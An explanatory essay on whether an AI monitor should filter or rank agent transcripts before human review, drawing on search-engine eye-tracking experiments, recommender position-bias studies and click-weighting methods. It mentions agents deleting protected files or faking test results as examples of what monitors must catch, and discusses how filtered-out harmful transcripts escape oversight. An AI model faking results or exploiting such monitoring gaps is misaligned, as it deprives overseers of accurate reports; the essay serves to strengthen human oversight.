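# Filtering versus Ranking in AI-Assisted Human Oversight

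## Two ways an AI can sort a reviewer's options

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check its outputs and actions and can correct its mistakes. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each run leaves a transcript, and developers run agents by the thousand. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere, call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical. Developers therefore often use a second AI to sort the output before people check it. This AI can rank the items and leave all of them in view, or filter them by removing some and showing the rest. Search engines, hospital software that sorts scans and programs that sift documents for lawsuits use the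 same two designs, and much of the evidence about how people respond to them comes from these older fields.

### One set of scores, two designs

Suppose a team has 10,000 agent transcripts and a review budget of 200, the number it has time to read. A few of the transcripts may show the agent deleting files it was told to leave alone or faking a test result. A monitor, meaning an AI system that reads another AI's actions or outputs, gives each transcript a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. In practice, the share that people review can be much smaller. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months, of which about 1,000 triggered the moderate-severity alerts that go to people.

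The team can build either design from the same scores. A ranking shows all 10,000 transcripts, with the most suspicious first. A filter removes transcripts before anyone sees them, usually those below a cutoff. The cutoff can be a rank (keep the top 200) or a score (keep everything above 0.8). If reviewers have time to read 200 transcripts, a rank cutoff always gives them that many, but a score cutoff might let through 60 one week and 900 the next. They would then have time for 140 more in the first week and leave 700 unread in the second.

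If the people reading the ranking stop at item 200, both teams read the same 200 transcripts and leave the same 9,800 in the unread remainder, which is everything no person looks at. *A New Ranking Principle for Multimedia Information Retrieval* formalizes this point. If a reader has a total time *T* and every document takes the same time Δ*t* to inspect, the reader gets through *n* = ⌊*T*/Δ*t*⌋ documents, and the best *n* to show are the top *n*, in any order. This result assumes that readers stop exactly when their time runs out and judge each item the same regardless of its position. Real readers do neither reliably, since an item's position in a list affects whether people look at it and choose it.

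How finely the AI scores items also limits the choice between filtering and ranking. The Noisy Channel's *ranked set retrieval* (2009), a post on a search blog, treats the two as ends of one scale. If relevance estimates are only yes or no, they justify two piles with no order within either. Finer estimates justify more tiers, and estimates that give every item a different score justify a full ranking. A monitor that returns only "flag" or "no flag" cannot support a ranking, however the interface displays its output.

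Recall and precision measure how well either design works. Recall is the share of the items that matter that the reviewer sees, and precision is the share of the items the reviewer sees that matter. In the notation of *Retrieval Evaluation*, by Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, recall is |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*R*| and precision is |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|, where *R* is the set of items that matter and *A* is the set the reviewer gets. If 50 of the 10,000 transcripts contain real misbehavior and 40 of those are among the 200 that the team reads, recall is 80% and precision is 20%.

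Precision and recall are measures of sets, so they apply directly to a filter's output. A ranking has no single value of either, because its top *k* items form a different set for every *k*. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* plots precision against recall as *k* grows and gets a saw-tooth curve, because each relevant item raises both measures, while each irrelevant one lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Whoever sets a filter's cutoff picks one point on that curve in advance, whereas a ranking lets the reader pick the point by deciding how far down to read.

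### Choosing an answer and searching a pile

"Review" can mean two different jobs. In one, the reviewer chooses an option from several, as when a doctor settles on a diagnosis or a rater decides which of two chatbot answers is better. In the other, the reviewer searches a large pile for a few bad items, as in monitoring and triage.

When a reviewer chooses among options, the options usually fit on one screen and compete, so removing one changes how the rest look. In a search for harmful transcripts, most transcripts are harmless, and whether one is harmful depends little on the others. A doctor whose software has dropped the correct diagnosis may notice that nothing left on the list fits the patient, but a reviewer reading 200 harmless transcripts cannot tell from them that a removed one contained sabotage. An experiment on diagnosis can therefore show that removing options helps people choose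 without showing that it is safe to remove transcripts from a monitoring queue. Some work, such as hiring, starts as a search through many applicants and ends as a comparison among a few.

### What it means to preserve judgment

Whether a design preserves the reviewer's own judgment comes down to four tests.

1. Reach: can the reviewer still get to the item?
2. Attention: does the reviewer in fact look at it?
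3. Ownership: is the reviewer's verdict on it their own, or a copy of the AI's?
4. Discovery: can someone find the AI's mistake later?

A design can pass some of these and fail others, as a hiring case shows. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) modeled an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before installing it. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. They worked out three ways to fit it into the existing process, in which a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every applicant and then met to draw up a shortlist.

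In the lightest version, the tool only screens out applicants who lack the mandatory requirements, a step the process already had, and the two people still score everyone else themselves. In the middle version, the AI's ranked list replaces their scores. They still meet and see every applicant who met the requirements, but they arrive without opinions of their own. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it requires opening each person's full score sheet. In the heaviest version, there is no meeting, and only applicants above a cutoff in the ranking get an interview. No human assessor has seen the applicants below it, and the people who make the later decisions "cannot reach or reconsider" them.

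The heaviest version fails on reach, and therefore also on attention and ownership. The middle version, a ranking that includes everyone, satisfies reach but is weak on ownership. The version that leaves the most human judgment in place is a narrow filter that only applies stated requirements. So how much judgment people keep depends a good deal on what a filter removes and on whether they form a view before they see the AI's, not just on whether the system is labeled a filter or a ranking. Brännström and colleagues derived these conclusions from the structure of the process, without observing recruiters at work. Experiments would be needed to show how strongly a visible ranking sways people.

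Whether a team discovers problems it didn't anticipate depends on what happens to the transcripts it doesn't read at first. Dubois and colleagues describe working with a database of 1,247 transcripts of models attempting cybersecurity challenges. They suspected that some models were refusing the tasks, so they wrote a scanner that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it found a few cases. Manual review then showed that models refused in many other ways, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. If the team had used the scanner as a filter and read only what it caught, refusals would have looked rarer than they were, and nothing would have corrected that impression. Their guide recommends drawing transcripts at random as well as by score, looking at cases that barely passed or failed, and deliberately oversampling rare but important categories. A team that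 uses a filter can still do this if it keeps the transcripts the filter removed. A complete ranking hides the transcripts at the bottom about as well as a filter would if the team never looks at them.

Accuracy is a fifth, separate question. A reviewer who copies an excellent monitor will usually be right without exercising any judgment, and one who reads every line with an open mind may still be wrong. The AI's accuracy also doesn't reveal much about the process around it. The municipality's three versions use identical scoring models but affect applicants differently. Brännström and colleagues use an existing term, the "framing trap", for the mistake of inferring the properties of a whole decision process from those of one component. Someone who cares only about correct verdicts might accept a design that fails on ownership, and this could be sensible for routine work. It is riskier for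 oversight, because developers measure a monitor's accuracy on cases whose answers they already know, but want people in the process largely for the cases where the scores fail in some way nobody has measured.

### The short case for each design

Ranking keeps every option available to the reviewer. If the monitor gives a dangerous transcript a low score, ranking delays its discovery, while filtering may prevent it. According to search theory, keeping everything also loses little. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) states the Probability Ranking Principle, under which listing documents by probability of relevance is the best strategy if each document's value does not depend on the others and the reader goes through them in order. The independence condition holds fairly well for a search through a pile of transcripts, though ten transcripts of the same fault are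 worth less than ten of different faults. It does not hold for a choice among competing answers.

A ranking also lets the reader decide when to stop based on what they have found so far, whereas a filter fixes the stopping point before they start reading. A team that is still finding sabotage at item 195 can ask for more time and continue to item 300, while one that has found nothing since item 40 can stop early. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) proves that, at each step, a rational reader of a ranking should either inspect the highest-ranked item they haven't yet inspected or stop. The proof assumes that higher-ranked items are better on average, and that every inspection takes the same effort and is equally informative about the quality of the list.

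The case for filtering is that human attention is limited. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for navigating long agent transcripts and lists the "human attention bottleneck" among the problems the tool addresses. A team that will never reach item 7,000 gains little from being able to open it. A screen that lists all 10,000 items may also give managers the impression that people are reviewing all of them, while a filter at least makes the limit on human review visible.

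The Noisy Channel's *set retrieval vs ranked retrieval* (2008) makes a related argument about search engines. A ranking doesn't clearly separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, so nobody can count the relevant ones. A good filter returns a set whose size indicates how many documents are relevant, and a random sample of that set would be reasonable to show. The second property is also useful in the monitoring queue, an application the post does not consider. A team can shuffle the 200 transcripts that pass a filter and hide their scores, so that reviewers know only that each one met the cutoff. In a ranking, by contrast, each item's position reveals the AI's opinion of it.

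A ranking can also offer some of the filter's advantages. A team can draw a line under item 200 and record that it read no further. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the transcripts scored 0.1 is bad, the team can also estimate what it missed. The sum of the unread transcripts' scores is the expected number of bad ones among them. But in the discussion under the 2008 post, its author pointed out that most ranking methods compute no such probability, only a number good enough to sort by. The remaining disagreement is about whether to give more weight to what a reviewer is able to reach, as defenders of ranking do, or to what a reviewer with 200 slots will actually look at, as defenders of filtering do.

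### Authority to select and authority to act

*Towards Selection as Power*, by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) of the Santander banking group's AI lab, distinguishes authority to act, which is the power to carry out a decision, from authority to select, which is the power to determine which options come up for decision and how they appear. The paper argues that a common reply to worries about either design, that a person makes the final decision anyway, confuses the two. In the example, the team makes the final decision, because only the team, not the monitor, can shut an agent down or clear it of suspicion.

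In their formal version, *Y* is the set of all admissible options and *S* is the subset that a person sees. A person with full authority to act can approve or veto anything in *S*, but a veto does not bring back an option that was left out. Even if every option shown satisfies every rule, the results can still drift away from what the institution wanted, a failure the two researchers call "cosmetic alignment". They count ordering and framing as selection too, so a ranking that shows all of *Y* does not avoid the problem.

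Their remedy is to let the AI score the options and write arguments for and against them, but not decide which ones people see. Fixed rules outside its control generate the candidates, choose which ones to show and randomize their order. The team with 10,000 transcripts could similarly let the monitor supply scores while people set the cutoff and decide how many low-scoring transcripts to read anyway. The researchers tested their architecture on simulated financial tasks with a small pool of candidates and no human participants. The tests are evidence that engineers can build this separation, but they can't show how much selection influences real reviewers.

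If selection is a form of power, showing people more options may not limit it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person confronts a momentous choice as their own, and drifting, in which inertia or procedure carries the person along. According to Ji, people can appear to opt while an AI system leads them to drift, and this "can arise amid abundant options" even when the system seems accurate and well supervised. Ji lists both the effects of ranking and the lack of visible alternatives among the causes of drift.

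Ji is writing about careers, medical treatment and other choices that may change what a person values. Working through a review queue is simpler, because the reviewer's question is settled in advance and the transcript usually contains an answer to it. Still, the objection applies to the ownership test. If a reviewer marks the third transcript in a list of 10,000 as dangerous because it is third, having the whole list does not make that verdict the reviewer's own. The verdict would be more the reviewer's own if they read the transcript before seeing its score or place, much as the recruiter and the hiring manager used to score the applicants before they met.

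## How the order of search results changes what people look at and choose

The theory behind ranking assumes that a reader judges an item the same way wherever it appears in the list. Since 2003, researchers have tested this assumption on people using search engines, often with an eye tracker, which records where on the screen a person is looking. Eye trackers detect fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye takes in most of what it reads. A results page suits these studies because it is a short ranked list in which the user can reach all ten results, and the experimenter can reorder them without changing any.

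People may choose high-ranked search results because they never look at some of the lower ones, or because they see both and prefer the result the search engine placed higher. Position bias includes both cases. It is the effect of an item's position, apart from its quality, on whether people look at it or choose it. Trust bias is the part of position bias that comes from believing that a high position signals quality. In oversight, a manager can prevent reviewers from skipping low-ranked items by requiring them to open every item in a batch, but this requirement cannot make them ignore what an item's position suggests about its quality.

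### Looking and clicking

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. According to *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018), Granka, Joachims and Gay had found a similar pattern in 2004, in one of the first such experiments: people spent nearly equal time looking at the top two results but chose the first clearly more often.

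Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. The students looked much less at the results below those, and rank made little difference among them. *Eyetracking in Online Search*, a review of this research by Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, reports that people viewed an average of three to four results per page, with less than two seconds on each. They looked beyond the first ten in under 5% of cases. They viewed results strictly in order, as the theory of ranking assumes, only about a fifth of the time. In roughly two thirds of cases they jumped around, usually skipping a single result.

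### Is it trust?

The first result might get more clicks because it is better. To test this, Joachims and colleagues ran a second phase with 22 more students, in which a server between the browser and Google controlled the order of the results. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges, who saw the results in shuffled order, rated how relevant each one looked.

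In the normal and swapped groups combined, relevance clearly affected which of the top two results people clicked, but being listed first also had a large effect of its own. When the judges thought the first result was better, people clicked only the first in 34 searches and only the second in 2. When the judges thought the second was better, people still clicked only the first in 15 searches and only the second in 9. When the judges saw no difference, the split was 20 to 4.

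The researchers called this trust bias and concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. Two years later, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) were more cautious. They concluded that position substantially influences clicks, but only conjectured that trust was the reason. Their caution was justified, because many students who clicked the top result probably never compared it with the second. Among those who clicked the top result in the first phase, the eye tracker recorded only 57% looking at the second result beforehand, a low share even allowing for looks it missed.

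*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) offers another explanation, that people satisfice, meaning they take the first result that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. It cites an experiment by O'Brien and Keane in which the bias appeared even when the results were plain text lists. Both explanations may produce the same clicks, but a person who satisfices judges each result on its merits and stops early, while one who trusts the engine gives its ranking more weight than their own judgment.

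### When the right answer is low on the page

An experiment at Microsoft Research comes closer to separating the two routes. In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) gave people twelve search tasks, each with a ready-made query, and placed the right result first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth on the page. Half the tasks were to find a particular website and half were to find a fact. The table shows the share of the 18 participants who looked at the right result, and the share who clicked it, on their first visit to the page.

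| Place of the right result | Website: looked | Website: clicked | Fact: looked | Fact: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 56% | 33% | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

People missed the right result both by not looking at it and by looking at it but not choosing it. When they wanted a website, many of the failures came from not looking. With the right result in eighth place, nearly half never saw it. When they were searching for a fact and the right result was in fourth place, 16 of the 18 people looked at it but only 3 clicked it. People looked at the right result for about as long in the fact searches as in the website searches, and often lingered on it, so hasty reading doesn't explain why so few clicked it. Averaged over both kinds of task, people clicked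 the top result instead 46% of the time when the right result was fourth or lower.

Guan and Cutrell suspect that people trusted the search engine's ranking over their own sense of relevance. A milder explanation is that a title and address are usually enough to recognize a website, but a two-line summary rarely shows whether a page contains a particular fact, so opening the top result is a quick way to find out. Under either explanation, position matters more when an item is hard to judge from its summary, and long agent transcripts are very hard to judge that way.

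Reversing the whole page has a similar effect. In the experiment by Joachims and colleagues, the average position of a clicked result was 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed ones. If people had chosen the same documents regardless of position, the average on a reversed page of ten would have been about 8.3, so the actual shift was roughly a quarter of that expected. Judges also rated the results clicked on reversed pages as slightly less relevant. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students examined the degraded pages more closely but still succeeded less often.

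Keane and colleagues ran their own reversal test in Dublin, on 30 science undergraduates who believed they were using Google. Google's top-ranked result drew 70% of first clicks when it appeared at the top of the page and 10% when it appeared at the bottom. Its tenth-ranked result drew 41% at the top and 2% at the bottom.

The Dublin and Microsoft experiments matter more because the Cornell papers are not independent of one another. Joachims, Granka and Pan worked together on several of them. *Eye tracking and online search*, a survey by the same group (Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues, 2008), traces three much-cited papers, including the one by Pan and colleagues, to only two experiments.

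### A replication with a different answer

In 2016, Schultheiß and colleagues reused Pan and colleagues' design with 25 students in Germany, with new tasks but the same normal, swapped and reversed pages. The students again noticed that something was wrong. They spent 16.5 seconds on a normal page, 23.4 on a swapped one and 37.6 on a reversed one, and made more than twice as many fixations on reversed pages as on normal ones.

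Their clicks, however, followed relevance more than position. The researchers compared the two using the F statistic, which is larger when a factor accounts for more of the variation in the data. For where people looked, F was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance, compared with 8.3 and 33.7 for where they clicked. On reversed pages, about half the first clicks went to the best result, which was at the bottom. Keane and colleagues had found only 10%.

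Position still affected what people clicked. The best result drew about 80% of first clicks when it was listed first, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last, so moving it down one place reduced its share nearly as much as moving it down nine. Nobody who saw the results in the normal order clicked any of the bottom five, but when the reversed page listed those five at the top, each drew up to 10% of the clicks.

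The study had 25 participants in three groups of about eight. That was enough to detect a doubling of viewing time, but the difference in the number of results clicked (2.1 on reversed pages and 1.4 on the others) was not statistically significant. One or two unusually patient students could also shift a group's average.

The sample is also too narrow to support the claim in the paper's title that people trust Google less than they did ten years earlier. Most of the students were in library and information management or related subjects, and the researchers suggest that courses on web searching may have influenced them. The students also couldn't write a new query, so if the results were poor, they could only read further down the page.

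The relevance ratings are another difficulty, because Pan and colleagues used outside judges, while in the replication each student rated the results after finishing the task. Schultheiß and colleagues count the students' own ratings as an advantage, since what matters is relevance to the person searching. But a student who had clicked a result and found the answer there had good reason to rate it highly afterward, which would make clicks appear to follow relevance more closely than they did. Still, the replication makes it hard to claim that people simply obey a ranking, since some users will find the best item even at the bottom of a list of ten.

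### AI answers at the top of the page

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the ranked results. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people in Melbourne in late 2025 as they did ten tasks on copies of such pages. On average, people spent 27 seconds per page looking at the summary and 15 seconds looking at all the ranked results together. The first ranked result received 9% of viewing time, compared with 31% in an earlier experiment with different people and a page that had only ranked results. Below the summary, clicks still fell steadily by rank.

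People can give most of their attention to whatever is on top without trusting it more. Of the 33 participants in this study who answered a question about trust, 12 found the AI summary more trustworthy than the ranked results, 15 found it less trustworthy, and 6 were undecided or saw no difference. Eight mentioned a need to check the summaries.

Allawati and colleagues always put the summary first, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content. They suspect that content played a part, because in earlier research on pages with advertisements at the top, the first ordinary result, not the ads, drew the most attention. People seem to look at the top position only if they expect to find something useful there.

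### What weakens the effect

Layout can reduce the influence of order. When researchers showed the same search results in a grid instead of a list, position affected people's selections much less, and they mostly chose the most trustworthy results, whether these were in the top or bottom row. In the Melbourne experiment, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling, and people spent four times as long looking at that part as at the rest. Fitting a whole batch on one screen should therefore spread attention more evenly, though this only works for small batches.

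Shuffling the items and asking for a judgment on each one looks more promising for review work. Keane and colleagues gave lists of results in random order to 14 other students from a similar background and asked them to rank every item. Their average rankings matched Google's closely, with a squared correlation of 0.91. The students who searched had often missed the best result when it was at the bottom of the page, but the second group could pick it out when they had to consider every item. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the second group had a different task and an hour to do it.

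The evidence on expertise is weaker. The German students' training may explain why they chose so well, but the replication had no untrained group for comparison. These experiments also don't show whether a warning would help, because the researchers who reordered pages kept the change secret. People spent longer looking at reversed pages, which suggests that they become more careful once they suspect something is wrong with a list. But Pan and colleagues found that extra care did not fully make up for a bad order, so a warning might not either.

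### Does reordering leave a person free?

None of the reordering experiments removed any results, and some people found the best one even when it was listed last. Starting at the top is also usually sensible, since people's own rankings agreed closely with Google's. An experimenter who reverses the page exploits that habit.

But the freedom to pick any item matters less when the order largely determines which ones a person considers. On pages of only ten results, moving the best result from the top to the bottom reduced its first clicks by between a third and six sevenths. Under the four tests, a reordered list passes on reach but often fails on attention. It may also fail on ownership, since people searching for a fact in Guan and Cutrell's study looked straight at the right result and chose a higher one.

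Position may matter less within a review batch than on a search page, because a reviewer who must give a verdict on each of 200 transcripts can't skip the low-ranked ones, and can flag the fourth without giving up the first. Outside the batch it matters far more, because nobody will scroll to item 6,000. People using a search engine also find out quickly when the order has misled them, because the page they open lacks the answer and they try another, whereas a reviewer who has read 200 harmless transcripts gets no such sign that the order was wrong.

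## Measuring and correcting position bias in recommenders and marketplaces

Eye-tracking experiments show where a few dozen people look, but companies that run recommenders and online marketplaces need to know how much position affects clicks across millions of visits. Their systems learn what to rank highly from past clicks, so if people clicked an item mainly because it was at the top, the system will keep putting it there. A team that retrains its monitor on reviewers' verdicts has the same problem, because the monitor's earlier scores determined which transcripts the reviewers read.

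### Two models of how people read a list

The position-based model splits a click into two steps. A person has to look at the item, and then has to find it worth clicking:

P(click) = P(examined at rank *k*) × P(relevant)

The chance that a person looks at an item, called the examination probability, depends only on the item's rank, while the chance that the item is relevant depends only on the item itself. Suppose the examination probability at rank *k* is 1/*k*, a curve used in the simulations in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016). Everyone then looks at the top item, half look at the second and a tenth look at the tenth. If 30% of the people who look at an item click it, it gets 300 clicks per 1,000 visits at the top of the list and 30 in tenth place.

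A ranking with this curve behaves like a gradual filter. Adding up 1/*k* over a list of 10,000 items gives about 9.8, so each person looks at roughly ten items on average. A filter that passes only the top ten leads to about the same number of looks, but all of them go to the first ten places. With the ranking, about three looks go to those places and the other seven are spread over the remaining 9,990. On a busy website, even the item at rank 5,000 gets an occasional look, but a review team that goes through its queue once will almost certainly miss it.

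In the cascade model, people read down from the top and stop when they are satisfied. If each item has a 20% chance of satisfying them, 80% of people reach the second item and about 13% reach the tenth. Unlike in the position-based model, an item's chance of being seen depends on what is above it. If the top item satisfied 90% of people instead of 20%, fewer than 2% would reach the tenth.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations of how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained the changes at the first few ranks. However, Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, shows that the model is easy to refute if taken literally. On Thumbtack, a website where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other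 professionals, some visitors contact nobody and still leave before the end of the list. Visitors who contact exactly two professionals contact the lower-ranked one first about 30% of the time.

The cascade model suits a person who needs one good answer better than it suits a reviewer who has to judge all 200 transcripts in a batch.

### Why the order has to be random

Ordinary click records can't separate position from quality. An item's click rate is the probability that people look at it times the probability that they click it once they see it. In a good ranking, both probabilities fall together, because people look less at the lower items and those items are worse. After enough random shuffles of the list, the average quality is the same at every rank, so any remaining difference in clicks comes from position.

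*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) measured position bias on two services that recommend research articles, the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef. Over five months, the recommender delivered about ten million recommendations in lists of six and shuffled roughly half of the lists. In the shuffled lists, the top place had a click rate of 0.189% on Sowiport and 1.276% on JabRef. These rates were 53% and 87% higher than the 0.123% and 0.683% that every place would have had if position had no effect.

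These users did respond to quality, and almost never clicked articles that the system had picked at random from the whole collection. In the shuffled lists, the article that the algorithm considered most relevant got about 29% more clicks than the average for its position. But all six articles in a list were usually somewhat relevant, so users lost little by choosing the first one. Position may matter less when the articles differ more in relevance. Collins and colleagues also cite two small user studies that found weaker position effects. In one, position mattered less than an item's appeal when the researchers encouraged people to examine the list closely, and in the other it had no effect.

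Thumbtack used a less disruptive method. In half of its traffic, it usually swapped one pair of professionals per search and left the rest of the list alone. It chose the pair at random from 11 pairs of places, which were every adjacent pair from first and second to tenth and eleventh, plus eleventh and nineteenth. Comparing the same kinds of professionals in both orders gives the relative value of the two places, and multiplying these ratios gives the value of any place relative to the top. For example, if second place is worth 0.6 of first and third is worth two thirds of second, third is worth 0.4 of first.

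Position had a large effect, which fell steeply over the first few places. Tenth place did slightly better than ninth, apparently because it was at the bottom of the page. Visitors' failure to look at lower listings may not explain the whole effect. Even in searches where visitors had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts fell more steeply with rank than Thumbtack's estimate of quality did. This is only weak evidence of trust bias, though, because visitors can scroll past a listing without considering it.

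LinkedIn measured position bias using experiments it had already run, so it didn't need to add new randomness. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, 2022) treated these experiments as instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change an item's position but don't otherwise affect whether people respond to it. One experiment had changed how advertisers bid, which moved ads up or down the feed without changing how well they suited the viewer. Another had changed the prediction of whether a suggested contact would accept an invitation, which reordered the suggestions for reasons largely unrelated to the viewer's interest.

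For one large ad campaign, moving up one place added 0.07 percentage points to the chance of a click, a 12% increase over the base rate of 0.58%. For suggested contacts, each place added between 3.8 and 6.3 percentage points to the chance of an invitation. The method assumes that every step up the list has the same effect. This can't be true for the contacts, because in the simplest version of the model the predicted invitation rate would reach zero after about five places. The figures are better read as averages than as the effect of any particular step.

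Without randomization, a team can overestimate or underestimate the effect of position. Thumbtack's earlier estimates, from ordinary records, overstated it. At LinkedIn, an ordinary regression on the invitation data put the effect of a one-place change at only 0.5 percentage points, far below the other estimates. A team therefore can't correct its records by applying a standard discount for position.

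### What people inspect and what they buy

A click on a search result mixes the decision to inspect an item with the decision to choose it. Hotel bookings separate the two, because people open a hotel's page before they pay. In the University of Chicago dissertation *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analyzed 166,036 hotel searches on Expedia. In about a third of them, Expedia showed the hotels in random order.

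When hotels were listed in random order, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to open a hotel in the first five places than one below twentieth place. But once they had opened a hotel, its place made no measurable difference to whether they booked a room. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than about 0.6 percentage points between the first five places and those below the twentieth. Highly placed hotels still got more bookings overall because more people opened them. Under Expedia's own ranking, highly placed hotels got more clicks and more bookings per click, as one would expect if Expedia put better hotels first.

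Ursu also tested whether people open highly placed hotels because they expect them to be better. Expedia sometimes put an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel in fifth place, which moved the fifth hotel to sixth place without changing its rank among the hotels. That hotel's chance of a click fell by about two percentage points. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks because reading down the list takes effort, not because people believe higher hotels are better. But some people may have clicked the advertisement instead, and the data don't record those clicks. The published version, *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018), reaches the same conclusions and estimates the average effect of one position at $1.92, down from $2.64 in the dissertation.

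The purchase result is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that if reviewers have to open every transcript in a batch, the order may have little influence on their verdicts. But people who open a hotel in 25th place have made an effort to reach it, and something about the listing probably attracted them. They may be keener to buy than people who open the top one, and this difference could hide some effect of trust in the ranking. The data also include only searches with at least one click, and overrepresent those that ended in a purchase. And a hotel's page, with its photographs and customer reviews, is much easier to judge than a long transcript.

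### Inverse propensity weighting

Once a company knows the chance that a person examined each item, called the "propensity", it can correct its click records. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 people see a list with plumber A first and plumber B tenth. A gets 300 clicks and B gets 40.

1. Estimate the examination probabilities with a small experiment. If moving the same plumber from first place to tenth reduces the clicks from 300 to 30, people examine tenth place a tenth as often as first.
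2. Divide each click by the examination probability of the place where it happened. A click in first place counts as 1/1 = 1, and a click in tenth place counts as 1/0.1 = 10.
3. Add up the weighted clicks. A has 300 × 1 = 300, and B has 40 × 10 = 400.
4. Train the next ranking on the weighted totals, which put B above A.

The correction works because the examination probability cancels out. If 40% of the people who look at B click it, its expected number of clicks is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40. Dividing by 0.1 gives 400, the number expected if everyone had looked.

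Joachims and colleagues tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The probability that users examined a result fell more gently than 1/*k* with position *k*, and its lowest value was about 0.12 times that of the top position. They then trained a ranking on 21 days of clicks and showed users its results mixed with those from the engine's existing, hand-tuned ranking. Users clicked more of the new ranking's results in 87 searches and more of the old one's in 48, with 83 ties. When the new ranking was compared with one trained on the same clicks without weights, users clicked more of the new ranking's results in 95 searches and more of the other's in 60, with 102 ties.

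The method needs a lot of data, because rare clicks carry large weights. If only 50 people had seen the list, B would have had about two clicks, and a third click would have raised its estimated appeal from 40% to 60%. In the simulations, training without weights did better on small datasets, but extra data barely improved it, while the weighted method kept improving. Capping the weights, known as clipping, makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias.

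Weighting also corrects only for people not looking at an item. It assumes that people who do look at an item judge it the same way wherever it appears. If some of them click the top item because they trust the ranking, the position-based model is wrong and, as Demsyn-Jones notes, the weights are no longer ideal. In a review queue, a team can easily record which transcripts people opened, so it doesn't need to estimate the examination probabilities. But the team can't tell from that record whether a transcript's position influenced the verdict.

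### Why removed items cannot be corrected for

Now suppose a filter removes a third plumber, C, before anyone sees the list. C gets no clicks, whether 90% of people would have clicked after looking or none would have. The examination probability is also zero, so the correction has no clicks to reweight and would have to divide by zero. Collecting more data does not help, because C would still have no clicks after a million visits.

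The main asymmetry between ranking and filtering is that weighting can correct for an item's small chance of being seen, but not for a zero chance. The occasional response to a rarely seen item can stand in for the responses it missed. The proof by Joachims and colleagues that weighting gives the right answer on average requires every relevant item to have an examination probability above zero. In *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) point out that services that show only the top *k* items break this condition, and they call the resulting error "item selection bias".

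They solve this by varying which items appear. In their simulations, the system kept the first *k* − 1 items and filled the last place with a random item from the rest. If a search has 125 candidates and five places, the last place goes to one of 121 items. If people examine that place 20% of the time, each of those items has a 1 in 605 chance of being seen, so a click on it counts as 605 clicks.

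With these weights, the system learned a ranking from the top five results that was about as good as one learned from complete lists. Ordinary weighting did much worse on the same randomized clicks because it considers only an item's position on the page where the click happened and ignores the pages where the item didn't appear. A system that randomizes its results therefore also has to record each item's chance of appearing and use it in the weighting. The simulations also had 100 million clicks per test, which few review teams would have.

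Researchers can estimate the value of hidden items without showing them, but only by making assumptions. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, adapted a method that the economist James Heckman developed for cases such as estimating how education affects wages when only employed people have wages to measure. Their version predicts from an item's features whether the system will show it, then uses that prediction to adjust a model of which items people click. In their tests, this was more accurate than existing corrections when position bias was moderate or absent.

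This approach extrapolates from the items people saw to those they didn't. That may be reasonable for products, where a hidden item usually resembles many visible ones. It is much less reassuring for a monitor, because the most important transcripts it removes are harmful ones that look harmless on the features it uses. A model that relies on the same features would probably make the same mistake.

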